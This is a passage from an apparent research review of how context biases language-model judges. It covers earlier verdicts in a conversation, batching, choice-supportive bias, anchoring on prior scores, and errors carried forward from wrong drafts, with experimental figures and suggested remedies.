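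The general shift towards "yes" may come partly from models learning from the history what counts as acceptable. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected most of the code, although Temkit counts two thirds of the items as acceptable. The rejected comments in the histories contain threats or hate speech, so an angry remark looks mild by comparison. If models are learning the standard this way, some of the changed verdicts are improvements. But this can't fully explain the shift in every model, because Llama 3.2 3B also moved towards "yes" after trivia questions, though less.

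The general shift and the contrast effect would also explain why negative histories had the stronger effect, by a factor of 1.52 when Temkit compared the sizes of the scores item by item. Both push the verdict towards "yes" after a mostly-"no" history, but they oppose each other after a mostly-"yes" history.

An earlier summary that Temkit posted with the code describes the effect as assimilation rather than contrast. The paper now describes both, with answers moving towards the history when it agrees with the item's expected verdict and away from it when it disagrees. A general shift towards "yes" could also produce this pattern, because Temkit set "yes" as the expected verdict for both the borderline and the good items.

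### Uncertain items and longer histories

Temkit measures effect size with d, the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Overall, d is −0.17. It is −0.15 for items on which a model always gave the same answer in fresh conversations, and −0.36 for highly uncertain items, on which its answers varied most. An item with ten readable answers counted as highly uncertain if at least three differed from the majority.

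This does not necessarily mean that models rely more on the history when they are unsure, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near one half. The effect is still a practical concern, because verdicts on borderline items change most easily. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history.

Histories of 50 exchanges had about the same effect as histories of five. Temkit concludes that a few skewed verdicts are enough to produce this effect. It tested this by placing five exchanges with mostly "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a history whose other 45 exchanges were evenly split. For two models judging code, the average score was between −0.36 and −0.39 in all three arrangements. But the same models averaged about −0.38 on the same items after balanced histories of the same length, so the five skewed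 exchanges may have added nothing.

The size of the overall effect is uncertain because Temkit's program couldn't extract a "yes" or "no" from 7.09% of the answers. About two thirds of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional replies. Answers were also missing more often in fresh conversations (9.71%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%). Temkit filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways and got values of d from −0.32 to −0.03, so the effect stays negative but could be close to zero.

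### Judges that see their own verdicts

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) tested models that had produced the earlier verdicts themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals, one after another, in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

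Part of that gap would appear even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts. In a batch of 30, each good proposal judged leaves one fewer among the other 29, which alone could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points. But in Li and Ding's statistical model, which controls for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance still lowered the chance of another acceptance for all three judges. For Claude, each of the last three verdicts had such an effect. This is better evidence of contrast than AMEL provides, although it comes from one set of proposals.

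The effect could still come from the proposals rather than the verdicts, because a judge that has just accepted a proposal has usually just read a good one. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) varied the earlier texts and verdicts separately. They had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 25 items per prompt, and stopped each model just before its verdict on a chosen item. They then replaced its earlier verdicts with those from another batch and kept the texts the same. This changed 7% to 23% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. Replacing the texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%.

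Earlier verdicts therefore have an effect of their own, but its size is harder to judge. The replacement verdicts didn't belong to the texts beside them, and the mismatch may have disturbed the models. When Xie and Alanwar instead used the verdicts the model had given when judging the same neighbouring items one at a time, only 2% to 12% of decisions changed. These percentages also count changes in either direction, so they don't distinguish assimilation from contrast.

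The direction of the shift can vary with the material. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared single and batched decisions about which research articles to include in a review. Batching tended to make a Llama model include more articles when relevant and irrelevant articles were more unevenly split, but it made the model include fewer in the one nearly balanced review. If most articles in the uneven reviews were irrelevant, as is usual, contrast would explain the extra inclusions. But the study used only one arrangement of batches, so the results could also be due to which articles happened to share a batch.

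### Choices that alternate and ratings that spread out

Showing a model its earlier answers can make it much less likely to repeat them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row. The models saw their earlier choices in only one of two conditions.

When both letters were supposed to have a probability of one half, seeing the record brought five of the six models close to an even split. GPT-6 Luna's share for the letter named in the instruction fell from 94% to 55%, and Gemma 4's fell from 74% to 50%. But these five models did this by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, whereas a fair coin would switch in about half. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while coin tosses would produce that split in about 12 of 48. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched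 in 41% of consecutive choices and still favoured the named letter.

When the letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 used the record to choose each letter in proportion to its probability. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. The other four models almost always chose the more likely letter, even when they could see the record.

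Unlike a judge, the models in this task had a target proportion, so compensating for earlier choices was a reasonable, if imperfect, way to follow the instruction. The results show that models can use a history to balance their answers. A judge that expected a mixture of verdicts might do the same, but the results don't establish that this caused the contrast in Li and Ding's experiment.

Earlier answers can also change how a model uses a numerical scale. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 to +50. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums alone, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, or all together. The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the rating grows in proportion to

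(amount of money)^ρ.

If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating. If it is near zero, the amount hardly matters.

| Condition | ρ | Effect of ten times the money on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Each sum alone | about 0.16–0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| Earlier ratings in view | about 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong |
| All sums together | about 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong |

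Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models used earlier ratings as reference points. This would be a kind of contrast, since a small gain gets a lower rating when there is a large one to compare it with. But the runs differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the models could see earlier ratings, their ratings were nearly proportional to the gains in some runs and almost the same for every gain in others. Perhaps the first few ratings matter a great deal, because a model that has given +45 to a £5 gain has little room left to rate a £10 gain higher. The experiment can't test this explanation because it didn't vary the earlier ratings while keeping the sums fixed.

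### Fresh contexts or mixed batches?

Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, and shuffled, balanced batches otherwise. The evidence for balancing comes from the one part of AMEL in which the models saw their own verdicts. Three models judged all 21 items for a question in a single conversation. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. When Temkit interleaved the items, there was no such trend.

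The rise may just reflect the items getting worse, as Temkit acknowledges in an appendix. Interleaving didn't bring the answers closer to those from fresh conversations. The average score was −0.116 for interleaved items and −0.015 for sorted ones, though changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the sorted batches.

In a larger test, Xie and Alanwar gave each model 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. Reshuffling changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and student answers, while trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. One model marked a student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, the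 five smaller models changed only 3% to 4% of their decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars.

Accuracy checks can miss these changes because errors on some items offset improvements on others. AUROC, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how well the verdicts separated the two classes, changed by no more than 0.033 in the five smaller models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), however, asking a judge to apply several criteria at once lowered its accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a small Qwen model more likely to mark each criterion as met.

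In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch left more than half of the changed decisions in place, because each item kept the same neighbours. With fifteen entirely different batches, the majority still disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8% to 18% of decisions.

Where the single-item verdict and the majority verdict across batches differed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the disagreement doesn't show that the single-item verdict is better. A fresh context keeps unrelated items from affecting a verdict, which matters for fairness, but it doesn't make the verdict right. A model judging an item alone may also lack a clear standard, which fixed examples in the instructions could supply without making the verdict depend on the other items in a batch.

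Li and Ding show that averaging over shuffled batches can identify the best item in a set, provided that it is clearly ahead of the rest. But averaging can mislead when comparing two groups, however many batches the experimenter runs. Suppose both items in group A have log-odds of acceptance of 0, and the two in group B have −2 and +2, so both groups average 0. If the context adds 1 to each item's log-odds, group A's acceptance rate becomes 73% and group B's 61%. Li and Ding avoid this by fitting a statistical model that estimates each item's quality separately from the effect of earlier verdicts.

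The main argument for batches is that they cost less, because each separate request repeats the instructions. Prompt caching reduces the cost of this repetition, since the provider stores the processed instructions and charges less to reuse them. Temkit assumes that fresh contexts rule out caching, but Xie and Alanwar point out that it still works if the instructions come before the item. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring the output and the initial cost of storing the instructions, a single-item request costs as much as 2,100 full-price tokens without caching and 300 with it. A batch of 25 costs 180 per item without caching and 108 with it. Providers only cache instructions above a minimum length, which is between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

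## Does seeing an earlier verdict on the same item change the new one?

An earlier verdict on the same item, unlike one on another item, is a possible answer that the model can repeat, adjust or reject. Experiments mostly find that the new verdict moves towards the earlier one. How far it moves depends partly on the source the model attributes the earlier verdict to.

### The first answer, shown or hidden

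In their latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B two options for each city. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true value, and the model chose correctly about three quarters of the time. On the second turn, the prompt showed either Gemma's first answer or the placeholder "xx". It also included advice that disagreed with the first answer, agreed with it, or was blanked out.

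Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. These averages weight the three kinds of advice equally, so we can estimate how often it changed its answer with no advice.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blanked out | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

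The middle row is the simplest comparison, because neither case gives the model new information about the city. Seeing its own answer stopped Gemma from ever changing it and left its confidence in that answer about 21 percentage points too high. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. They found the same effect on answer changes in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

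In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes wrote a wrong answer into its first reply. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it wasn't simply copying its first reply. The bias also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on the model recalling facts from training.

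### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

Suppose a model gives option b a probability of 0.70 of being correct, and a program then draws the answer b at random from the model's output. The draw depends on chance and on what the model already computed from the question. It contains no further information about the city, so

P(b is correct | question, b was drawn) = P(b is correct | question) = 0.70.

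On the second turn, the model has the same weights and the same question in its context, so it can make the same estimate again. Seeing "b" shouldn't raise that estimate. People, however, may have forgotten the reasons for their earlier choice, and the choice can stand in for those reasons.

A model's earlier answer can still be slightly informative. If the model reached it through long reasoning that is no longer in the context, the answer summarises that reasoning. Small changes in wording also shift a model's probabilities, so its answer to one version of a question is weak evidence of how it would judge another. Neither reason seems enough to justify a rise of 21 points on a question that the model answers with a single letter.

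The model should choose b again if b is still the more likely option. The mistake is the extra confidence, which can make the model resist good advice. Confidence does seem to affect what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) directly changed Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signals, and the model declined to answer more often when they lowered these signals.

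These experiments measure confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. Asking a model how sure it is may give a different result. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities track whether the answer is right.

Using "My answer is xx" as a placeholder for the model's first answer complicates the comparison, because the first prompt warned that any reply not in the form "My answer is:a" or "My answer is:b" would be scored wrong. The model may treat its first reply as a failure and rely more on the adviser. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence hardly changed when both its answer and the advice were blanked out, which is reassuring. But GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers in that condition, and its confidence fell by about 15 points.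 The placeholder, the mention of another model or the invitation to change the answer could have caused this. A cleaner test would give the question and the advice in a fresh conversation that never mentions a first answer.

### How much should contrary advice count?

Suppose a model's confidence in b is 0.80, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. The adviser would choose a 30% of the time if b were correct and 70% of the time if a were correct. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence in b should be

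(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

If the model starts with 0.80 confidence and the adviser disagrees, it should become less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the amount given by Bayes' rule. A change that large would lower confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37 and reverse the verdict. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 0.90. Gemma's changes after agreement were only 1.095 times the Bayesian amount, which would raise confidence to 0.91.

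The points at which Gemma switched show the overreaction more directly. With two options, switching makes sense only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching makes sense below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Although the prompt made clear that the adviser was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched its answer unless it was fairly confident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

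All the switching points come from trials in which the first answer was hidden. When a model can see its first answer, its bias towards that answer counteracts its overreaction to advice. After contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low with the answer hidden and 9 points too high with it shown. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was 34 points too low with the answer hidden and less than 1 point too high with it shown. GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low with the answer shown. Hiding a model's earlier answer therefore removes one bias but can leave the model more easily swayed by bad advice.

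### Does it matter whose answer it is?

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. The researchers conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

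This is the reverse of how Gemma should weigh the evidence. Another model's answer deserves more weight than Gemma's own, which deserves almost none, because the other model may know something that Gemma doesn't. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which might have made Gemma discount the answer regardless of its source. Testing a prompt that describes Gemma's own accuracy as unknown would help to separate the effect of the source from the effect of that description.

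Where an answer appears may also matter more than what the prompt says about who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rated their own work more favourably when it appeared in one of their earlier replies, but that stating who wrote it had little effect. Statements about identity can matter in other tasks, though. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that in 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and Gemini favoured job candidates or software that matched the identity the prompt had given the model.

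Telling a model that it wrote an argument for a wrong answer can also make it abandon a correct one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. In a new session, each model answered a question and, if it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option. They gave either no source for the argument or a note saying that the model had produced it earlier, when asked the same question.

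The note made all seven models change their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 64.3% to 83.0%, while Gemma-4-26B's rose by only 0.9 points. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models give extra weight to what they take to be their own output. But the comparison condition named no source, so a note crediting another model might have had the same effect. The note also misleadingly implied that the model had been trying to answer the question, and a model that accepted this would have some reason to doubt its current answer.

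Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only answers that were initially correct, so every change was an error. We therefore can't tell whether the models would have changed wrong answers as readily in response to arguments that corrected them.

### A score from an earlier judge

Programs that put a draft through repeated revisions often give the judging model the previous score along with the new draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the next score. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one.

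The researchers used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt didn't mention earlier attempts, and another said that the text was a revision. A third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. They ran each combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 calls in total.

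The table compares the version that included a prior score with the version that had no information about earlier attempts.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
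| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of those seven barely did. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. Claude's interval is wide because the change in its scores varied greatly from text to text, and with only 20 texts the average is uncertain despite the thousands of calls. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by less than 0.05 for code reviews.

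Every prior score in the experiment was below the pass mark, so the results can't show whether a high score would raise the next one. The version with a score also included an attempt number, and a judge might mark a text down because it is supposedly on its fourth attempt. Comparing this version with the plain revision notice therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

It is also unclear how much a judge should ignore the score. The researchers knew it was random, but the judges couldn't have known. A sensible judge who learned that a competent colleague had given the same text 2 out of 5 might well lower a 4.5 slightly. The prompt didn't say whether the score was for this text or an earlier draft, and a score for an earlier draft would be weaker evidence.

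### The number or the rejection?

If a judge anchors on the earlier score, or treats it as a colleague's opinion, it should react more to a 1.0 than to a 3.9. If it reacts only to the fact that the item was rejected, it should lower its own score by the same amount for either, since both are below the pass mark.

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined this more closely in GPT-4.1, starting with one piece of creative writing. The average score was 5.00 with no information about earlier attempts, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Including a prior score in the prompt raised the probability that the new score would begin with the digit 4 from 0.074 to 1.000, almost regardless of whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the score matters much more than its value.

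However, this measurement could easily miss an effect of the prior score's value. Once the first digit is certain to be 4, its probability can't rise any further, but the judge could still give 4.2 after a low prior score and 4.5 after a higher one.

On a summary that the researchers used to test remedies, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the prior score. A straight line through the published averages gives the following estimates.

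| Prior score in the prompt | GPT-4.1's score for the summary |
|---|---|
| None | 4.25 |
| 1.0 | about 3.4 |
| 3.9 | about 4.2 |

A prior score of 3.9 had almost no effect here, although it was also a rejection, so this looks like ordinary anchoring on the number. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores and attempt numbers, the new scores no longer depended on the value of the prior score, but their average was still 0.457 lower than with the same warning and no prior score. GPT-4.1 may therefore react both to the number and to signs of an earlier rejection, and the warning may remove only the reaction to the number.

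Testing two texts on one model isn't enough to settle this. A better test would include scores above the pass mark, the word "rejected" without a score, and an irrelevant number in the score's place. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves call for the last of these.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check 441 messages from a system that screens marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly, and for each of these the researchers presented one of the two wrong labels as the earlier verdict.

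GPT-4.1's accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76.3% with no earlier label to 68.5% with a wrong one. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly with no label, 17 (10.2%) changed to the wrong label shown in the prompt. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because GPT-4.1 chose that wrong label for 11.4% of the 219 messages without seeing it, compared with 18.7% when it was in the prompt.

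That increase of 7.3 points is nearly as large as the 7.8-point fall in accuracy, so almost all the additional errors matched the label in the prompt rather than the other wrong label. In this task, at least, GPT-4.1 responded to the specific label in the earlier verdict. If the presence of a verdict had merely made it less sure, we would expect its new errors to include both wrong labels.

GPT-4.1 was also less likely to correct a wrong label when it saw it. The older classifier had mislabelled the other 222 messages, and GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the label but only 11.3% when it did. The revision notice alone had almost no effect, with 23.0% corrected.

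Every earlier label in these tests was wrong, so the results show how much harm a wrong label can do, but not whether passing labels along lowers accuracy overall. In normal use, some labels would be right and could help the model.

### Which remedies worked?

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. On the summary, it increased the drop in GPT-4.1's score from 0.429 to 0.633 and made the score follow the earlier number more closely. On the marketing messages, when no earlier label was shown, it led GPT-4.1 to correctly judge more of the messages that the older classifier had mislabelled (36.9% instead of 21.6%) but fewer of the others (68.0% instead of 76.3%). Even with step-by-step reasoning, showing a wrong label reduced these figures to 22.5% and 62.6%.

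The warning to disregard earlier verdicts didn't reduce the total effect on the summary's score, but it helped with some of the messages. On messages the older classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct judgements changed to that label. On messages the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer when it saw the mistaken label (22.5%) than when it didn't (29.7%). The warning may work better on categories than on scores, but each result comes from GPT-4.1 on one set of material.

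Prompts have also had mixed effects on choice-supportive bias. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the bias depends heavily on prompt wording and may be weaker in larger models. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, measured how much more readily models credited a chosen option with good features than a rejected one. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this gap from 0.120 to 0.088 in GPT-4o but increased it from 0.070 to 0.282 in a large Qwen3 model. Training the models on 2,500 examples designed to separate facts from choices worked better, reducing the gap to 0.010 in GPT-4o and 0.028 in the Qwen3 model.

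The simplest remedy is to leave the earlier verdict out of the judge's context, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend when it has no bearing on the task. If the earlier verdict is informative, a program can collect the new one independently and then combine the two, weighting each judge by its measured accuracy. This uses the information in the earlier verdict without relying on the model to weigh it correctly. Keeping earlier verdicts out of the context is harder in a revision loop, where the model may need to see its failed attempts to avoid repeating them.

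## Do past mistakes and feedback lead to correction or to more mistakes?

In most experiments, models do worse after seeing errors, sometimes even when the prompt labels them as errors. A record of which of its answers were right can help a model predict its future results, but a different model usually learns at least as much from the same record.

### Errors in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result, without writing out any reasoning. The paper tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, and all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more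 than half of its runs.

The paper counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the task went on, and the researchers found two causes by rewriting the history. Length alone lowered accuracy, which was worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history.

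Three larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters) were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The paper suggests a link with in-context learning, since a model that is good at continuing patterns may also continue a pattern of mistakes.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking other models to reason step by step didn't protect them from the effect of earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. The software also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help them approach each turn afresh. The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their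 earlier answers.

That observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. Suppose the true total is 40, the history gives it as 45, and the next number is 10. A model that continues from the history will answer 55, and one that adds everything up again will answer 50. Under the rule, 55 is correct and 50 is wrong, so models that ignored a faulty history should have scored badly. If this test instead counted the true total as correct, the models without thinking may have lost marks for adding correctly to a wrong number, and part of their decline would come from carrying old errors forward.

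Asking models to recheck the previous total on every turn helped little. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context and their accuracy collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, and Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer the fewer turns its context contained.

The researchers also read notes on agents' failed runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning, in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a shopping task and 48% on simulated household chores. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't do any better, and the researchers had no corrected histories to compare with.

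### Wrong drafts of the same problem

In a revision loop, the model sees errors on the same problem it has to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. The eight tasks included competition mathematics, science questions and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and took the wrong solutions from those models. The table shows accuracy on two of the larger sets.

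| Model | Game of 24: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Science: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
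| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 23.3% | 47.8% | 27.1% | 20.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a typical drop of 10–20%, but the drops in this table range from 17 to 53 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B scored 13.2% on the science questions, which have four options, so guessing would score 25%. This suggests that the model often adopted an answer from the drafts.

The commercial models changed much less. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 7.5 points on any of the four mathematics tests, and sometimes lost none. They were evaluated only on those tests, which had 60 problems in total, so it's hard to say whether the small drops are real.

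The prompts with drafts were also longer and gave the model an extra task, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy. It is also reasonable to give some weight to a plausible solution from a capable model, so telling the models that the draft is wrong would be a fairer test of whether they were making a mistake.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

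Cheng and colleagues did this and also warned the models against copying the answer. On most tasks, accuracy still fell well below what the models achieved without a draft. General knowledge was the exception.

In the Game of 24, solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than solutions written without one, even when the prompt had said that the draft was wrong. Each solution, such as 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8), can be drawn as a tree of operations, and two solutions are more similar when fewer edits are needed to turn one tree into the other. Together with the fall in accuracy, this similarity suggests that the models kept some of the draft's mistakes, though some similarity is harmless because part of a wrong draft may be sound.

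The researchers then looked only at runs in which the model had declared the draft incorrect. The Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. On one set of competition problems, it scored 16.4% in these runs, compared with 40.2% without a draft. Selecting these runs should have raised its score, because a model is probably more likely to spot an error in a problem it can solve.

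GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also declined gradually when it revised its own work over several rounds, seeing its previous attempt, right or wrong, each time. By contrast, the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts improved steadily.

### Why did thinking help in only one of the experiments?

Errors hurt the Qwen3 models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment but not in the running-total task. The models had thinking turned on in both, so the model family can't explain the difference. The instruction to check the draft doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-32B scored even lower on the science questions without that instruction, at 22.7% with one wrong draft.

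The difference more likely comes from the tasks. A model can work out a running total from the words and the dictionary without using its earlier answers, but a hard science question can't be answered so simply. The draft also contains a worked argument, while the running-total history contains only numbers. Because the experiments differ in both respects, they can't show which matters more. Adding plausible but wrong working to the running-total history would help to separate the two effects.

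Cheng and colleagues found two partial remedies. In one, the model first plans its own strategy, then keeps only the steps of the draft that seem correct and useful. This raised Nemotron-32B's score on one set of competition problems from 65.5% to 92.0%, above the 80.4% it scored without a draft. But on a task about computer programs, Qwen3-32B's score rose only from 54.9% to 62.9%, still far below the 75.8% it scored without a draft. The method also at least doubles the computation needed.

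The other remedy is to train the model to start over once it has found an error. GPT-OSS-20B's score after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one mathematics test, but by less than 7 points on the other three. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

### Removing a model's earlier replies

If past errors lead to new ones, leaving out a model's earlier replies might help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers kept the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with either a one-sentence summary or a placeholder. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the user's next message, and GPT-5 compared their answers with ones written using the full history.

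The models often gave better answers with the summaries than with the full replies. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and also removing the user's messages lowered it much more. The earlier replies in these tests came from the original chatbots, not the models being tested. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies, leaving them out often made little difference. About 36% of the later messages in these conversations made sense on their own, so the history could hardly have mattered for those.

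To find harmful effects, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for errors and habits that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 found them in 104 of 729 turns, or 14.3%. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

Huang and colleagues then took 96 of these turns and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, Haiku found no carried-over errors. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", apparently mistaking the filler for its own work. The researchers conclude that the content of the earlier replies, more than their length, caused the errors. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the filler contained nothing that GPT-5.2 could plausibly carry over. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered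 again with the original history.

Their test with school mathematics problems is more informative. The user reveals the details over several messages, and models tend to guess an answer too early. Leaving out the model's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy lost in this format. As with the running total, the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't need its earlier answers.

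### Examples that include corrections

A history can also include the correct answers. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) gave models eight examples, each with a text, the label the model had predicted and the correct label. The prompt ended with a new text and the model's prediction for it, and the model had to supply the correct label. The researchers expected this to work better than ordinary labelled examples.

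They tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 datasets and varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. The table shows the macro-F1 scores for film reviews, on a scale from 0 to 100.

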